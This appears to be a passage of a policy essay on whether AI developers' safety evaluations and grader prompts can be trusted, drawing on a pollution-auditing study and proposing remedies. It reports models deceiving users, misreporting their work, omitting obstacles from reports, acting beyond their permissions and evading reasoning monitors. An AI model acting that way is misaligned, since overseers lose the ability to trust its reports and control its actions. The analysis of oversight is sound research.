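The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) supports some of the Midas Project's criticism. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. The index recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind make theirs measurable. It finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, which reviewers describe as a "moving goalpost".

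Microsoft has argued that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while the understanding of risk is still developing (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). This is reasonable for dangers that nobody can yet measure well, such as help with novel weapons. The argument is weaker for a failure rate on a fixed test, where staff could choose a number beforehand and explain any later departure from it. Using numbers doesn't guarantee good practice either. METR lists xAI as one of only two companies whose policies rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, yet xAI received a failing grade overall in the index.

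Developers do publish a good deal of bad news about their own models. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave more harmful answers than its predecessors. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported in the GPT-6.2 card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also determined that the model was the first it had released outside the company to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Thezvi credits OpenAI for admitting this instead of dodging it.

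### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, is the best evidence that internal tests can stop a release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users about its work.

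Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at complex tasks and was less likely to stop before finishing. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. A company looking for a reason to release the model could have emphasized the improvements and described the rest as a trade-off, so OpenAI's decision not to launch it is evidence of restraint.

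OpenAI's reported decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra's release is weaker evidence that the company acted against its commercial interest. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after its models attacked Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Another incident soon after a launch could have cost the company more than a delay.

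OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have accepted a result in November that it would have rejected in September. The press accounts of the September decision give no score or pass mark, so they don't show which happened.

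Jain said OpenAI would fix the fault by keeping the same base model and using reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, Engadget reports. If the rewards came from graders similar to those that had found the fault, a better score on the next test would partly reflect the model's training to satisfy such graders.

None of this evidence shows whether staff at any company skewed a grader prompt in favor of release. The Midas Project's cases concern the wording and scope of policies, and a company can weaken a policy while grading every transcript fairly. Published regressions and a shelved model show that graders can produce unfavorable results, but a slightly lenient prompt would hide small regressions while large ones still appeared in the report. If the previous model failed 3% of the time and the new one fails 6%, the grader might put the new rate at 4.5%, and the developer could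 publish that as an honest report of a regression. Only a record of the discarded prompts and their scores could show whether that had happened.

### What changed pollution auditors' reports in Gujarat

Better evidence about auditors comes from environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit yearly audits and normally hire and pay the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

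About half of the plants, chosen at random, continued under the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants ordinarily reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which was often too little to cover the measurements. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these checks earned more.

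Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants as compliant, while 59% of the check readings exceeded the limit. They placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where only 19% of the check readings fell. The regulator could already strike off auditors for false reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, but these rules had not stopped the false reporting.

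Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particle readings still fell in the narrow band, compared with 14% of the checks. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect.

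Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and AI grading differs in several ways. A grader model earns no fee and cannot be rehired. The incentives act on the people who choose and instruct it, so changing how the grader is paid would achieve nothing. Many of the Gujarat auditors also apparently made up readings, whereas a developer's staff could bias a score while believing that every verdict was correct.

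Pollution also has a standard unit and an agreed method of measurement, so a second reading is a fairly good check on the first, but experts often disagree about whether a model's answer is harmful. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, so the regulator had far more power than anyone has over an AI developer's choice of grader.

AI transcripts are easier to check than the Gujarat pollution audits in one respect, because a saved transcript stays the same. The median check visit in Gujarat took place ten days after the auditor's, and the pollution could have changed in between.

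If dozens of models from many developers scored just below published limits, outsiders would have good reason to investigate, although a single score such as Grok 4.1 Thinking's 49% proves nothing. Outsiders can look for this pattern only if developers publish numerical limits, which is another argument for the index's recommendation.

### Remedies and what each one would fix

Developers can largely prevent staff from choosing a grader prompt for its favorable scores by finalizing the prompt before the new model produces any test transcripts. To keep the prompt private, they could publish only its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text, which would let an auditor confirm later that nobody had changed the prompt. If staff found a mistake in the prompt, they could correct it and report the score under both versions.

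They could also keep tuning but choose the prompt that agrees best with human labels rather than the one that gives the best score. Or they could report the average score across several defensible prompts. In the earlier example, the average across all five would centre on the true 2% with a standard deviation of 0.18 points, making it fairer and more precise than the score from any single prompt.

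Publishing how often the grader agrees with people would reveal a lenient prompt, if staff measure the agreement on the new model after training ends. Agreement rates don't help with selective reporting, because a developer can have an excellent grader and still leave out a bad result.

Hiding which model wrote a response prevents the grader from favoring a model by name, but staff can still choose a grading prompt based on the scores it produces. The developer should therefore also hide the models' identities from the people who tune the prompt. If they see results only for models A and B, they can't tell whether a revision helps the model awaiting release. This works less well when the new model has a recognizable style or is obviously more capable.

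A developer can state in advance which score crosses a threshold, which models the rule covers and what happens if the result is unclear. xAI's policy specified the score, but the company could still argue about which models the policy covered. A rule also needs to specify what to do if a test is saturated or broken. Otherwise staff will have to improvise when the pressure to release is greatest.

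Rules fixed in advance can still be weak. Gallagher argues that auditing achieves little if companies write easy standards for themselves, and points to financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules under a federal regulator. Gallagher also presents Dean Ball's view that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical details. An expert body could start with the more manageable task of setting rules for validating graders, without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

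The closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat readings is for outsiders to regrade stored transcripts. Suppose the developer reports failures in 1.5% of 10,000 conversations and the true rate is 2%. In a random sample of 2,000, the developer's grader would flag about 30 and an accurate outside grader about 40. If the outsiders had tested new conversations instead, chance alone could explain that gap. When both graders score the same transcripts, reviewers can read the ten or so on which they disagree and see which grader was right. The outsiders have to draw the sample from all the runs, including discarded ones, or the developer could still leave out the worst.

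Independently paid auditors could help with all three problems if they can see the records and decide what they publish. Developers currently have most of the bargaining power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to a five-day evaluation of GPT-6 Astra and got four business days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

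Evaluators can have ties to developers besides payment. METR takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models encourage it to stay on good terms with them. Accenture is Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation and also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. A central fund would reduce evaluators' financial conflicts but not their dependence on developers for access. Randomly assigning evaluators would also be hard, because the field has only a few dozen organizations and a biology specialist can't replace a cybersecurity team.

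### What laws and agreements require

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the process. None of the provisions described here sets an accuracy standard for grader models.

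The auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That could include the models that monitor and grade other models, but the signatories didn't commit to having those models tested. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no testing method. The board committee may be more useful, since auditors could report a problem to people who didn't run the tests.

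California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that wrote its grading rules into the framework would have to follow them. But the law also gives developers a reason to promise less. Gallagher says that Anthropic met its obligations with a thinner document than its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

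At the time of the accord, no law required outside evaluations, according to NPR. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit that checks only whether a company followed its own framework could leave the grader prompts unexamined, unless the framework covers them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing the reinterpretation of thresholds after a test. Developers that sign it must define risk tiers by what models can do, and METR quotes the requirement that these tiers "are measurable". The requirement doesn't mention graders, but staff can't reliably place a model in a tier without knowing how accurate their measurements are. Anthropic's Tier 2 for influence campaigns would be hard to defend as measurable until the company can test lasting effects on real people.
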